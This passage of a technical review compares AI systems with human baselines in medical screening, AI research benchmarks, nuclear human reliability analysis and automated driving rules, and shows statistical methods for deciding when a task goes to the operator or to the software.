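The largest comparison by breast density is a study of 306,839 British screening cases by Annie Ng's team at Kheiron Medical Technologies, which Henderson reported on in 2024. It compared the company's AI with a single human reader. The human reader found slightly more cancers in fatty breasts, though not significantly, and the AI found significantly more in dense ones. If this crossover holds, the AI should read the harder images, the reverse of what the drone experiments suggested. The MASAI results are consistent with this, since AI support raised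 the share of cancers found in extremely dense breasts from 60.0% to 71.1%, a larger gain than the 6.7 points overall.

AI performance also falls as breast density increases. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI performs well in breast screening, but density complicates the picture* describes a Norwegian analysis of 200,000 examinations in which an AI's AUC fell from 0.955 in the least dense breasts to 0.857 in the densest.

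When the researchers counted only the cancers that screening had found, the AI's decline was no longer significant. Human readers had seen these cancers, so this count leaves out many that dense tissue hid. Interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds, have the opposite bias, because the human readers didn't act on any of them. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* (2025) reports that the AI flagged 41.2% of interval cancers in the data from Ng's team, with the highest share in dense breasts. A fair comparison has to include both kinds of cancer. Even then, a flag on an old mammogram doesn't prove that further tests would have found the cancer at the time.

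Researchers can vary the quality of a scan, unlike a woman's breast density. In *Inconsistency of AI in intracranial aneurysm detection*, Goelz, Laudani and colleagues (2025) scanned a model head containing three aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries). They used 21 radiation doses and two ways of computing the image, and repeated each combination three times, for 126 scans. Lower doses give poorer images. A commercial AI searched the scans for aneurysms, and five neuroradiologists said whether they could see each one.

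| Aneurysm | Size | AI marked it | Neuroradiologists saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle cerebral artery | 4 mm | 92.9% | 99.8% |
| Anterior communicating artery | 4 mm | 74.6% | 98.6% |
| Basilar artery | 2 mm | 2.4% | 95.4% |

The neuroradiologists saw every aneurysm at every dose above 2 milligrays. With the hospital's standard image processing, the AI consistently marked both larger aneurysms only at 8 milligrays and above. With the other method, it also missed one of them in some scans at 15 and 19 milligrays, although radiologists expect a higher dose to produce a better image. Goelz and colleagues suggest that the AI had seen few such scans in training.

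The comparison overstates the human lead because the two tasks were different. The AI had to search the whole head, while the neuroradiologists answered a question about each of the same three aneurysms 126 times, so they soon knew where to look. Every scan contained aneurysms, so the experiment can't show how often the neuroradiologists would have reported one that wasn't there. American regulators had also cleared the software only for aneurysms of at least 5 millimetres, and all three were smaller. The experiment is much better evidence that the AI's performance depends on the scanner settings than for a human baseline of 95% or more.

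### Retinal screening in Thailand and since

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness. In 2020, Thailand had about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist to read, which could take ten weeks. Google's AI had reached more than 90% accuracy in earlier tests and could answer within ten minutes.

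For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses who used the AI in 11 clinics. The AI gave no result for eye photographs below a set quality. In busy clinics with poor lighting, it rejected more than a fifth of photographs, and those patients had to visit a specialist on another day. Nurses were frustrated, especially when they thought a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye.

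An accuracy rate that leaves out rejected photographs can therefore be misleading. If a system rejects 21% of photographs and judges 95% of the others correctly, it gives a correct answer for only 75% of all the photographs. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Beede reports that the team changed the procedure during the study so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected photographs together with the patients' records, and patients had to travel only if a specialist thought it necessary.

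Accuracy results followed two years later in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), which analysed 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics. The human baseline was the performance of the regional specialists who checked the same photographs, which made it the right one for the decision. The AI found 91.4% of sight-threatening cases and the specialists found 84.8%, a significant difference. Their false-alarm rates were 4.6% and 4.5%. Photograph quality remained a problem, and a 2026 review, Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, gives rejection rates in Thailand of 8% to 39%.

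In the most thorough recent comparison, *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025), Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues ran eight commercial systems on about 200,000 screening visits in London. They compared the systems with primary graders, the trained staff who look at each patient's photographs first and whose work the systems would take over. They concluded that all eight detected the more serious stages of the disease at least as well as these graders.

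That conclusion depends on what counts as a correct answer from the grader. For moderate to severe disease that had not yet reached the most advanced stage, the graders said the patient needed a referral in 95.4% of cases, and all eight systems scored higher, from 96.7% to 99.8%. But a system's answer counted as correct if it reported any disease or couldn't assess the image. The graders reported some disease in 99.4% of these cases, and only three systems beat that.

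The comparison also favoured the graders, because the programme's final grade was taken as the correct answer, and more senior staff rechecked only 10% of the patients whom the primary grader had passed as healthy. If the grader missed something in the other 90%, the mistake was counted as correct. Rudnicka and colleagues acknowledge this bias.

Some systems had the reverse of the problem in Thailand, giving patients a clean result from photographs that people couldn't read. The programme's staff finally judged about 5,600 visits to have unreadable photographs. The published hit rates, with and without these visits, imply that the systems flagged between 36% and 96% of them. People found older patients' photographs harder to grade, possibly because cataracts cloud the picture. Over a longer period, among patients with the most serious active disease, primary graders correctly referred 99.4%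 of those under 30 but 91.7% of those aged 75 or more.

### Time allowed as the changing condition

In knowledge work, whether people or AI systems do better may depend on how much time each has. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, showed this in 2024 with RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. With two hours in total, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. The 32-hour comparison used a different human baseline, however, because it counted the best of several experts' attempts.

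*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested a narrower skill, choosing useful experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. On RE-Bench, a good researcher who writes code slowly can get a low score. In TasteVal, the person or model only describes the experiments, and a separate AI writes and runs the code. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first.

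Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts for eight tasks, with at least two on each task, and used the best attempt at each task as the human baseline. The experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to study the relevant research for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, but didn't let them use AI to design or interpret experiments.

The main measure is:

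compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs to reach a score / computing time the model needs to reach the same score

The comparison uses the lower of the expert's and the model's final scores. If the expert finishes after 40 hours with a score that the model reached after 20, the multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 achieved a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost $282 on average for the model and $9,123 for an expert.

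This baseline is harder to beat than an average expert's score. If experts' scores on a task follow a bell curve, the best of three will be about 0.85 standard deviations above the average, and the best of two about 0.56. The model's multiplier, by contrast, is an average over six attempts per task. Beating the best expert attempt is strong evidence that the model is more efficient than a typical expert on these tasks. But the baseline rises as researchers recruit more experts, so a multiplier of 2.3 would be a stronger result with ten experts per task.

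The comparison also depends on the conditions. The tasks gave quick, reliable feedback on each experiment, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant. P_auto may therefore fall when feedback is poor, but no expert attempted this version, so we don't know whether the experts or the model would then be ahead. The experts might have lost less, because the strongest ones measured how much results varied by chance before trusting an improvement, which the model Fable 5.1 rarely did.

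### Faults in published baselines

Jaffe and Sherburn describe their experts and conditions in unusual detail. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines in *Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations*. They concluded that the methods were generally not rigorous or well documented enough to support claims that AI outperforms people. Common faults include using a handful of colleagues or online workers to represent people in general, giving people and models different questions or instructions, and reporting a single human score with no margin of error.

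They recommend that, before testing anyone, researchers state which population the baseline represents and recruit enough people from it to detect a difference that matters. People and models should get the same items and, as far as possible, comparable instructions, time and tools. Researchers should report the uncertainty of both scores and describe the participants, their training and their pay, so that readers can judge whether the baseline fits another use.

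Even a careful procedure can raise a human baseline. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a separate test from TasteVal, compares human and model judgements of which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Experienced researchers discussed their disagreements before giving final scores, and the test includes only judgements in which they had strong confidence. On the 92 pairs that remained, the estimated agreement among people was 77%, and the model Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time. The 77% figure is a reasonable standard for a panel judging clear cases, but one researcher working alone on ordinary proposals would probably agree with colleagues less often.

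*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI's chemical and biological knowledge, has similar requirements. A developer should state how many people took part in the human baseline, their qualifications, how it recruited them and what resources they could use, or explain why there is no baseline. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three leading developers' reports against the standard and found many of the recommended details in only some of the reports, and a few in none.

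*HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 tests of how well AI answers questions about images. Only 49 reported a human baseline. Of those, one gave the screen resolution and one gave a time limit, so a designer can't tell how long people had per image in the other 48.

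## Predicting human error from the task and the conditions

Engineers can't always recruit professionals and test them. The system may not have been built yet, or the condition may be too rare or dangerous to stage. For example, engineers can't wait for reactor accidents to learn how often operators misread failing instruments. In these cases, they have to predict the human baseline from a description of the task and the conditions.

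### Multiplying a basic error rate

Nuclear engineers have long predicted human error. To calculate the risk of an accident, they need a failure probability for the operators as well as for each pump and valve. They use human reliability analysis (HRA) to estimate the operators' human error probability, which equals 1 − P_man. In many versions of HRA, the analyst starts with a nominal error probability, the rate expected in ordinary conditions, and multiplies it by performance-shaping factors, which represent circumstances such as stress or poor displays.

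In SPAR-H, a simple method for predicting human error that Idaho National Laboratory developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the analyst first decides what kind of task it is. The nominal error probability is 0.01 for diagnosis, which means working out what is happening and what to do, and 0.001 for action, such as turning a switch. The analyst then rates eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, training, procedures, displays and controls, fitness for duty, and working practices. For each factor, the nominal probability is multiplied by 1 if the rating is ordinary, by more than 1 if it is worse, and by less than 1 if it is better.

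Suppose an operator has to diagnose a moderately complex fault under high stress and with poor displays. The NRC's 2005 manual for SPAR-H gives these conditions multipliers of 2, 2 and 10, so the plain product is:

0.01 × 2 × 2 × 10 = 0.40

A plain product can exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability. Extreme stress, high complexity and misleading displays have multipliers of 5, 5 and 50, which would give 12.5. When three or more factors are worse than ordinary, the analyst therefore applies a correction, where N is the nominal probability and M the product of the multipliers:

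error probability = N × M / (N × (M − 1) + 1)

In the example, the corrected probability of an error is 0.40 / 1.39, or about 0.29, so P_man is 0.71. The correction multiplies the odds of an error instead of its probability, so odds of 1 to 99 become 40 to 99.

The correction can change who gets the task. If an automated system would get the diagnosis wrong 35% of the time, it does better than the operator by the plain product but worse by the corrected figure. The rule can also leave the predicted error rate almost unchanged when a task becomes harder. Extreme stress and poor displays are only two factors, so the correction doesn't apply and the rate is 0.01 × 5 × 10, or 0.50. Adding moderate complexity brings in the correction, and the rate becomes 0.503.

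### Where the multipliers come from

*The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) traces each multiplier to its source because the SPAR-H manual didn't explain the numbers clearly. Most come from THERP, a 1983 handbook of error rates for nuclear plants. Where THERP had no suitable entry, SPAR-H's developers borrowed from other methods or used their own judgement.

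| Number in the example | Value | Source in THERP |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal rate for diagnosis | 0.01 | Control-room staff fail to diagnose an abnormal event within 30 minutes |
| High stress | 2 | Multiplier for skilled staff with a heavy task load |
| Moderate complexity | 2 | Error rate of 0.002 with four alarms at once, against a nominal 0.001 |
| Poor displays | 10 | Error rate of 0.01 for an ambiguously labelled valve, against 0.001 for a clearly labelled one |

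The multiplier for poor displays is a ratio between two kinds of valve label. The developers applied it to diagnosis as well as to action, although none of these entries describes a person diagnosing a fault from a poor display.

The numbers also changed as the developers revised the method. In the 1995 version, stress and complexity were a single factor, with a multiplier of 2 in a case like this one, and poor displays in an old plant had a multiplier of 5. The predicted error rate for the same operator and fault would have been 0.10 instead of 0.29. The multiplier for having no written procedure rose from 10 to 50 between the two versions. The developers chose most of the multipliers for better-than-ordinary conditions by judgement.

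SPAR-H can still give a designer something that an ordinary test can't easily provide, a curve of human performance across a whole range of conditions. For the time available, the curve follows THERP's figures for diagnosis:

| Time to diagnose the event | SPAR-H multiplier | Predicted error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | None (failure assumed) | 100% |
| 20 minutes | 10 | 10% |
| 30 minutes | 1 | 1% |
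| 1 hour | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| 1 day | 0.01 | 0.01% |

Suppose an automated system makes the same diagnosis immediately, with an error rate of 5%. If the person's error rate falls by a constant proportion per minute between 20 and 30 minutes, the two error rates are equal at about 23 minutes. With less time than that, the system should make the diagnosis. But if real operators needed twice as long as THERP assumes, the rates would be equal at about 46 minutes, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the mistake.

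### Simulating the operator's steps and attention

An error probability doesn't describe how a failure would happen, so some researchers write programs that go through the task as a person would, by noticing something, interpreting it, choosing a response and carrying it out. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) reviews such models for aviation, where engineers want to test a cockpit design before pilots fly it.

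Some components are well-established laws about time. According to Fitts' law, the time needed to point at a target rises with the logarithm of its distance divided by its width, so halving a button's width always adds the same delay. According to the Hick–Hyman law, people take longer to decide when they have more options. Other components represent attention. In one theory, a person can choose only one response at a time, so someone who hears two alarms must choose a response to the first before choosing one to the second. In another, people have separate capacities for seeing and hearing, and for spatial and verbal material, so a spoken message should interfere less with reading a map than a written one.

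A simple simulation can turn such delays into an error rate. Suppose an operator has four seconds to judge each road image. On average, the operator takes 0.3 seconds to notice the image, 1.6 to search it, 0.6 to decide, and 0.5 to reach and press the button, for a total of 3.0 seconds. If the total follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6 seconds, the operator will be late on about 5% of images. If fog adds 0.8 seconds to the search, the operator will be late on 37%. These figures are invented, and in real use somebody would have to measure how much fog slows the search.

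Cognitive architectures are programs that combine memory, perception and reasoning in one model. They can predict workload and mistakes as well as how long a task takes. With formal models, engineers can prove that a property holds in every situation the model covers. For instance, they can check whether any sequence of events would leave a pilot mistaken about which mode the autopilot is in. The proof applies to the modelled pilot, so how well it holds for a real pilot depends on the assumptions about what that pilot would notice and remember.

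### The reference driver in UN Regulation 157

Regulators already use a very simple simulated person to set a standard for automated cars. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane without the driver's supervision. It first allowed this at up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. The regulation includes a model of a skilled, attentive driver. When another car cuts in, this reference driver responds as follows:

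1. The driver perceives a risk once the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, and takes 0.4 seconds to assess it.
2. Another 0.75 seconds pass before braking begins.
3. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to a limit of 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared.

The automated car should handle any cut-in that this driver could have handled without a collision. For each combination of speeds and distances, the model gives a yes or no instead of a probability, so P_man is either 1 or 0.

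The braking limit assumes a road friction of 1.0, typical of a dry road with excellent grip. With these figures, the reference driver needs about 91 metres to stop from 100 km/h. If rain limits braking to 0.5 g, the stopping distance grows to 119 metres, and the car is still travelling at about 60 km/h at the 91-metre mark. A regulator who applied the dry-road figures in rain would require braking that the tyres can't deliver.

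Lowering the braking limit corrects only part of the problem. A careful person drives more slowly in the rain, and someone who had slowed to 85 km/h could again stop in 91 metres. The model leaves out this adjustment because the reference driver's speed is an input, which makes the human baseline too low. Rain on the windscreen may also delay when a person notices the other car, but the model still uses 0.4 seconds, which would make the baseline too high. There's no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

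Recordings of real drivers also cast doubt on fixed delays. In *A farewell to brake reaction times?* (2016), Markkula, Engström and colleagues analysed 116 rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes. Drivers typically began to brake less than a second after the car ahead started to grow rapidly in their view, and they reacted faster and braked harder when the situation was more urgent. This suggests that no single delay can be right for both a sudden and a gradual cut-in, though it doesn't refute the regulation's total delay of 1.15 seconds, which starts from a different event. In another model, which Engström and colleagues later fitted to real crashes and near-crashes, response time depends on how quickly events depart from what the driver expected.

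Regulation 157 remains the UN's rule for automated lane keeping. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation on automated driving systems in general. The draft relies heavily on the manufacturer's documented safety case. Its standard is also a competent and careful human driver, so manufacturers and regulators will still need to establish how such a driver performs in rain or fog.

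### Predictions tested on reactor crews

The best test of human reliability analysis (HRA) took place in a full-scale reactor simulator in Halden, Norway. In NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), 14 licensed crews dealt with simulated accidents, and 13 teams of analysts predicted how often crews would fail at each task. The teams produced 14 analyses, using methods that ranged from SPAR-H and THERP to detailed narratives of how a crew might go wrong. The crews didn't know the scenarios in advance, and the staff who scored them hadn't seen the predictions.

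The crews faced two kinds of accident, each in an easy and a complex version. In the first kind, a tube broke in one of the steam generators, which use hot water from the reactor to boil a separate supply of water. The crew had to find the damaged generator and isolate it before a deadline. In the easy version, every crew did so in time. The complex version differed only in that the radiation readings that normally reveal the leak failed, and seven of the 14 crews missed the deadline.

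Many of the predictions for the hardest tasks were far too low. One team predicted a 2% error rate for the task that half the crews failed. The table shows some predictions that another team, from Mexico's national university, made using ASEP, a simplified version of THERP.

| Task | Crews that failed | Predicted error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the reactor pressure, easy version | 1 of 14 | 0.4% |
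| Lower the reactor pressure, complex version | 2 of 14 | 2.5% |
| Respond to a leaking relief valve that was hard to diagnose | All | 2.5% |
| Start emergency cooling after missing the first deadline | 0 of 7 | 31.2% |

The prediction for the leaking valve was clearly wrong. The evidence against the last prediction is weaker, because even if the true error rate were 31%, all seven crews would succeed about 7% of the time. In the tube-rupture scenarios, crews had to keep interpreting the state of the plant while following the right procedure, but the team had assumed that they no longer had anything to diagnose at that point.

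The analysts also disagreed with one another. Even after the NRC set aside the highest and lowest predictions for each task, the rest differed by a factor of up to about 100 in the tube-rupture scenarios, and by about ten or slightly more in the other accident, a loss of the steam generators' water supply. If an automated system had an error rate of 5% and predictions for the operator ranged from 0.5% to 50%, a designer could justify choosing either the system or the operator by picking a method that favored that choice.

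Two teams used SPAR-H and still disagreed. One was from the NRC and the other from Idaho National Laboratory, where the method originated. The NRC team classed most tasks as action only, which has a tenth of the nominal error rate of diagnosis. It counted misleading instruments as a complexity problem, while the Idaho team counted them as a display problem. By the manual's values, the error probability is 0.001 × 5, or 0.5%, for an action with high complexity and 0.01 × 50, or 50%, for a diagnosis with misleading displays. Although the NRC team could cite the manual for its choices, its predictions for the hardest tasks were too low, and the Idaho team's weren't.

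One pair of teams is too few to separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. The NRC therefore ran a second study in an American simulator, partly to compare analysts who used the same method. The NRC reports that the second study's conclusions largely agreed with those of the first.

Analysts were better at explaining how crews would get into difficulty than at predicting how often they would. Those who wrote out possible failures as stories often described what later happened in the simulator, but the error rates they predicted weren't consistently closer to the results than other analysts' predictions. A designer might therefore learn from such an analysis that a failed sensor will mislead the operator, and redesign the display, without having a usable figure for P_man.

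### Why people are harder to model than machines

Engineers can model a machine because they designed it. Wang and Pinto point out that a model of its operator has to account for psychology, behaviour and social influences, which are much harder to express in equations. Even people with the same training can behave very differently. The Halden crews were all licensed, worked at the same plant and followed the same procedures, but only half found the broken tube in time. The NRC links such differences to teamwork, leadership, a sense of urgency and willingness to act on one's own knowledge. Most methods predict how a typical crew will perform, and that prediction may not fit any actual crew well.

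People also contradict their own earlier judgments. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues gave 72 examiners some of the same fingerprints again after about seven months. The examiners repeated 89% of their decisions that two prints came from the same person, and were less consistent on comparisons they found difficult. Because the prints were the same, the differences must come from the examiners or their circumstances.

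Tiredness, boredom and workload could explain some of this variation, but nobody can observe them directly. Wang and Pinto report that different measures of workload often disagree, and that too little work can worsen performance as well as too much. This matters for people who supervise automation, because they may have nothing to do for hours. Boring and Blackman note that THERP, unlike SPAR-H, allows for the effects of too little stress. An analyst using SPAR-H could therefore rate a bored operator's stress as ordinary.

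When a task gets harder, people may change how they do it. Drivers slow down in the rain, and the drivers in the crash recordings braked harder when the danger was greater. In the reactor simulator, seven of the ten crews analysed in the complex water-supply accident missed the first deadline for starting emergency cooling. Most analysts applied a rule from THERP under which a crew that has failed once is more likely to fail again. But all seven crews started cooling before the reactor core would have been damaged. By then the plant's condition had changed, and the crews had new information. A model that carries the first failure forward without accounting for what the crew will see next can overestimate human error.

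The same accident shows how factors can combine in ways that multiplying them doesn't capture. The crews had enough time to start the cooling if they noticed that the steam generators were running out of water. But two of the three water-level readings were wrong, and the crews didn't question them because they were busy with the procedure for restoring the water supply. One step of that procedure also made the remaining water run out sooner. An analyst could have correctly rated the time as adequate and the displays as misleading, but the time was adequate only for a crew that the displays hadn't misled. Boring and Blackman acknowledge that the factors may neither multiply nor act independently. Some also overlap, so an analyst can count the same problem twice, once as stress and once as complexity.

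More data would help settle such questions, but the errors that matter most are rare. When none of 14 crews fails, the NRC's calculation puts the true error rate between about 0.01% and 13%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure. Extreme stress is even harder to study, because it would be unethical to make people believe their lives are in danger. Simulators avoid the danger, but crews who know that an accident isn't real may behave differently, as radiologists did in the laboratory. Crash records come from real danger, but rare events and missing details limit what researchers can learn from them.

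Introducing an automated system can change how well people perform without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found a growth in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, and differences between the patients could explain part of the fall. If the AI caused the fall, a baseline measured before its introduction would overestimate how well the same doctors perform when the AI fails.

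Lack of practice doesn't weaken every skill equally. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand and scan the instruments fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these harder tasks. Multiplying the error rate for every task by the same factor to account for lack of practice would miss this difference.

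The reference driver in Regulation 157 has a similar limitation. It represents an attentive person who is already driving, which makes it a reasonable standard for the automated car. But it would greatly overestimate how well someone would drive if they had been watching a film and had to take over in a hurry, so a designer deciding when to hand over control needs a different baseline.

### Using rankings and bounds instead of exact rates

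Many practitioners would accept that the error rates are rough, but they can reply that an analyst doesn't need an exact rate to find out which tasks are hardest, or whether the operator could plausibly do better than the system. The NRC gives this view some support, concluding that the methods are reasonable in principle but not robust, and that they can often identify what makes a task difficult.

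The NRC found that the predictions ranked tasks by difficulty more accurately as a group than individually. As a group, they put the four hardest tube-rupture tasks in the right order. They didn't clearly separate the five easier tasks, but the crews' results barely separated them either. Individual analysts often got the order wrong, and some predicted similar error rates for tasks of very different difficulty. In the water-supply accident, the analysts as a group correctly expected more trouble in the complex version but wrongly expected the second chance to start cooling to be harder than the first. Averaging several independent analyses therefore seems safer than relying on one.

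Correctly ranking conditions by how hard they are for the operator still doesn't show where the crossover point is. Even if fog is harder than rain for the operator, it may be harder still for the software. A designer can learn more by combining a measured error rate with a predicted ratio. Suppose an operator misjudges 4% of images in clear weather, and analysts expect fog to multiply that rate by between three and six. The operator's error rate in fog would then be 12% to 24%. If the software misjudges 40% of images in the same fog, it should hand over to the operator, but at 5% it should not. At 18%, the prediction doesn't show which is more accurate, so the designer knows to test real operators in fog.

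This works only if the range includes the true error rate. Some engineers treat certain HRA methods as deliberately cautious, meaning the true error rate should be no higher than predicted. ASEP's developer used this argument to justify the method's simplicity, yet an ASEP analysis predicted a 2.5% failure rate for a task that every crew failed. The NRC found that no method's predictions were consistently too high or too low, and concluded that the results don't support using any of the methods to set safe limits. It recommends combining the detailed narratives of some methods with the more repeatable calculations of others. Its newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, divides a human action into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams. An analyst who uses it is less likely to overlook diagnosis, as several teams did in Halden, but must still judge which conditions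 apply.

Bounds that follow from time or physics are safer than bounds that depend on a choice of multipliers. If a warning gives the operator two seconds, and finding and pressing the right button takes at least three, P_man will be close to zero however well trained or motivated the operator is. A driver travelling at 100 km/h on a wet road that allows braking at 0.5 g can't stop within 60 metres, even with no reaction time, because braking alone takes about 79 metres. If the driver must stop within that distance, the designer can conclude that a handover at that moment would be too late without knowing how alert the driver is.

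## Estimating the operator's performance during use

Time and physical limits settle the comparison only in extreme cases. In other cases, a prediction made before release describes a typical operator, but the person on duty may be unusually good in fog or may have slept badly. Okamura and Yamada proposed having a program record this operator's performance, so that it can replace the general estimate of P_man with a personal one.

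### Updating the estimate from manual results

Suppose the software gets 70% of foggy images right, and an operator has inspected 20 foggy images by hand and got 16 right. The operator looks better, but anyone can have a good run over 20 images. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when evidence arrives, shows how much the record is worth:

1. Before the first image, the program treats every value of P_man between 0 and 1 as equally likely. This has the same effect as having already seen one success and one failure.
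2. The program adds the 16 successes and four failures, which makes 17 and 5.
3. The new estimate of P_man is 17 / 22, or 0.77.

There is a 95% chance that the operator's true performance lies between 0.58 and 0.92, and an 80% chance that it is above the software's 0.70.

For the next image, only the estimate matters, so the operator should inspect it. Showing that the operator is better takes many more images. If they keep getting 80% right, the lower end of the range passes 0.70 after about 85 images, 65 more than the program has so far. If they get 77% right from the start, it takes about 150 images.

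A designer who has tested other operators has a better starting point than assuming that all success rates are equally likely. If the others averaged 65% in fog, with a standard deviation of about ten points, their results count as roughly 13 successes and 7 failures. Adding this operator's 16 successes and 4 failures gives 29 and 11, and the estimate drops to 0.725. The lower estimate treats part of this operator's good record as luck, which is sensible if the operator is like the others but underrates one with far more training.

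### When the record is incomplete or out of date

The calculation assumes that someone tells the program which answers were right. In road inspection, the repair crew finds out only where the inspector reported a pothole. If 30 of 100 images show a pothole, an inspector who finds 24 of them and raises seven false alarms gets 87 images right, and the crew confirms 77% of the reports. A second inspector who reports only the ten most obvious potholes misses 20 and gets only 80 images right, but the crew confirms every report. A program that learned only from the crew's visits would therefore rate the second inspector above the first, who is more accurate.

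The crew could also check a random sample of the roads that the inspector passed. Another solution is to mix in images with known answers, as airport screening software does when it inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags. This measures how often a screener misses the inserted weapons, which may be easier or harder to see than real ones.

Comparing the operator's answers with the software's is cheaper, but much less informative. Suppose the question is yes or no, the software is right with probability a, and its errors are unrelated to the person's. Then:

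P_man = (share of answers that agree − (1 − a)) / (2a − 1)

If the software's accuracy is 0.70 and the operator agrees with it on 62% of images, the operator's estimated accuracy, P_man, is 0.32 / 0.40, or 0.80. Dividing by 0.40 magnifies the sampling error, so after 100 images the standard error is about 12 points, compared with four if the operator's answers could be checked against the correct ones. If the software's accuracy is no better than chance, as in the simulated storm, the formula divides by zero. The formula can also overestimate the operator's accuracy when the operator and the software tend to make errors on the same images. If this raises their agreement to 70%, the estimate for an operator who is right 80% of the time is 100%.

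Even if every answer is checked, manual results exist only for the images the operator chose to inspect. Suppose half the foggy images are easy for the operator, who gets 95% of them right, and half are hard, at 65%. The operator inspects 80% of the easy images and 20% of the hard ones, and hands the rest to the software. They get 89% of the inspected images right, but would get only 71% of the others right. If the software gets 78% of those others right, the operator is handing them over sensibly, but a program that used the 89% figure to estimate the operator's accuracy on them would warn the operator about over-trust.

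To avoid this, the program could assign one image in ten to the operator at random and base the estimate on those alone. It could also ask for the operator's answer to every image before showing the software's. Of the 22 experiments on AI advice that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 did something similar, with separate steps for the decision and the advice. In daily work, asking first uses up the time that the software was supposed to save, and it is impossible in tasks such as steering, where the operator and the software can't both act.

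The operator's skill also changes, so old results gradually stop reflecting it. A common remedy is to shrink the old counts whenever a new result arrives. If the program multiplies them by 0.98 each time, a result from 34 images ago counts half as much as a new one, and the whole record never counts for more than 50 images. That is too few for the test above to distinguish an operator who is right 80% of the time from a system that is right 70% of the time, except after a lucky run. Shrinking the counts faster would track tiredness better but make the estimate even less certain. The Polish colonoscopy study suggests that people may lose skill while they rely on a system, which is also when they produce no new results. The estimate should therefore become less certain as weeks pass without manual work, even if no new failures have lowered it.

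### Trying the person or using the current favourite

Okamura compared the user's choice to a gambler's choice between two slot machines, and a program that assigns images has the same problem. Using the option that currently looks better gives the best expected result on the current image. Trying the other option may give a worse result now, but it may also show that the other option is better.

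Always assigning images to whichever has the higher estimated accuracy, the operator or the software, works badly. A program that starts with every value of P_man equally likely has an initial estimate of 0.50 for the operator. If the software's accuracy is 0.70, the program would give every image to the software, and its estimate for the operator would stay at 0.50 even though the operator gets 80% right.

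Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, avoids this by giving each option a share of cases equal to the probability that it is best. For every image, the program draws a random value of P_man from its current range of plausible values and gives the image to the operator if the draw is above 0.70.

| Operator's record in fog | Estimate of P_man | Chance of an image going to the operator |
|---|---|---|
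| No images yet | 0.50 | 30% |
| 12 right out of 20 | 0.59 | 15% |
| 16 right out of 20 | 0.77 | 80% |

The program still gives some images to an operator who got 12 out of 20 right, and each one lowers the expected number of correct answers by about 0.11. With 10,000 foggy images to come, that small loss is worth accepting to find out whether the operator has been unlucky or has improved. With 30 left, the program should use whichever of the operator and the automated system currently looks more accurate.

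When a single failure is serious, it can be unacceptably risky to hand control to an operator who will probably do worse than the automated system, just to improve an estimate. Regulators are unlikely to let a car do this with its driver, for example, so such trials should be run in a simulator.

### Asking the operator

The easiest way to estimate P_man is to ask the operator. Operators already act on their own estimate. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments in which operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant could run three parts of it by hand or leave them to automatic controllers. The operators rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in themselves. A statistical model based on these ratings and each operator's general bias explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much they used the controllers.

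*Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992) reports that operators did not always use the controllers well when a fault affected only one kind of control. They switched to manual when automatic control became impossible, but very few switched to automatic when a disturbance impaired manual control. The rest carried on by hand, even when this led to a catastrophic failure.

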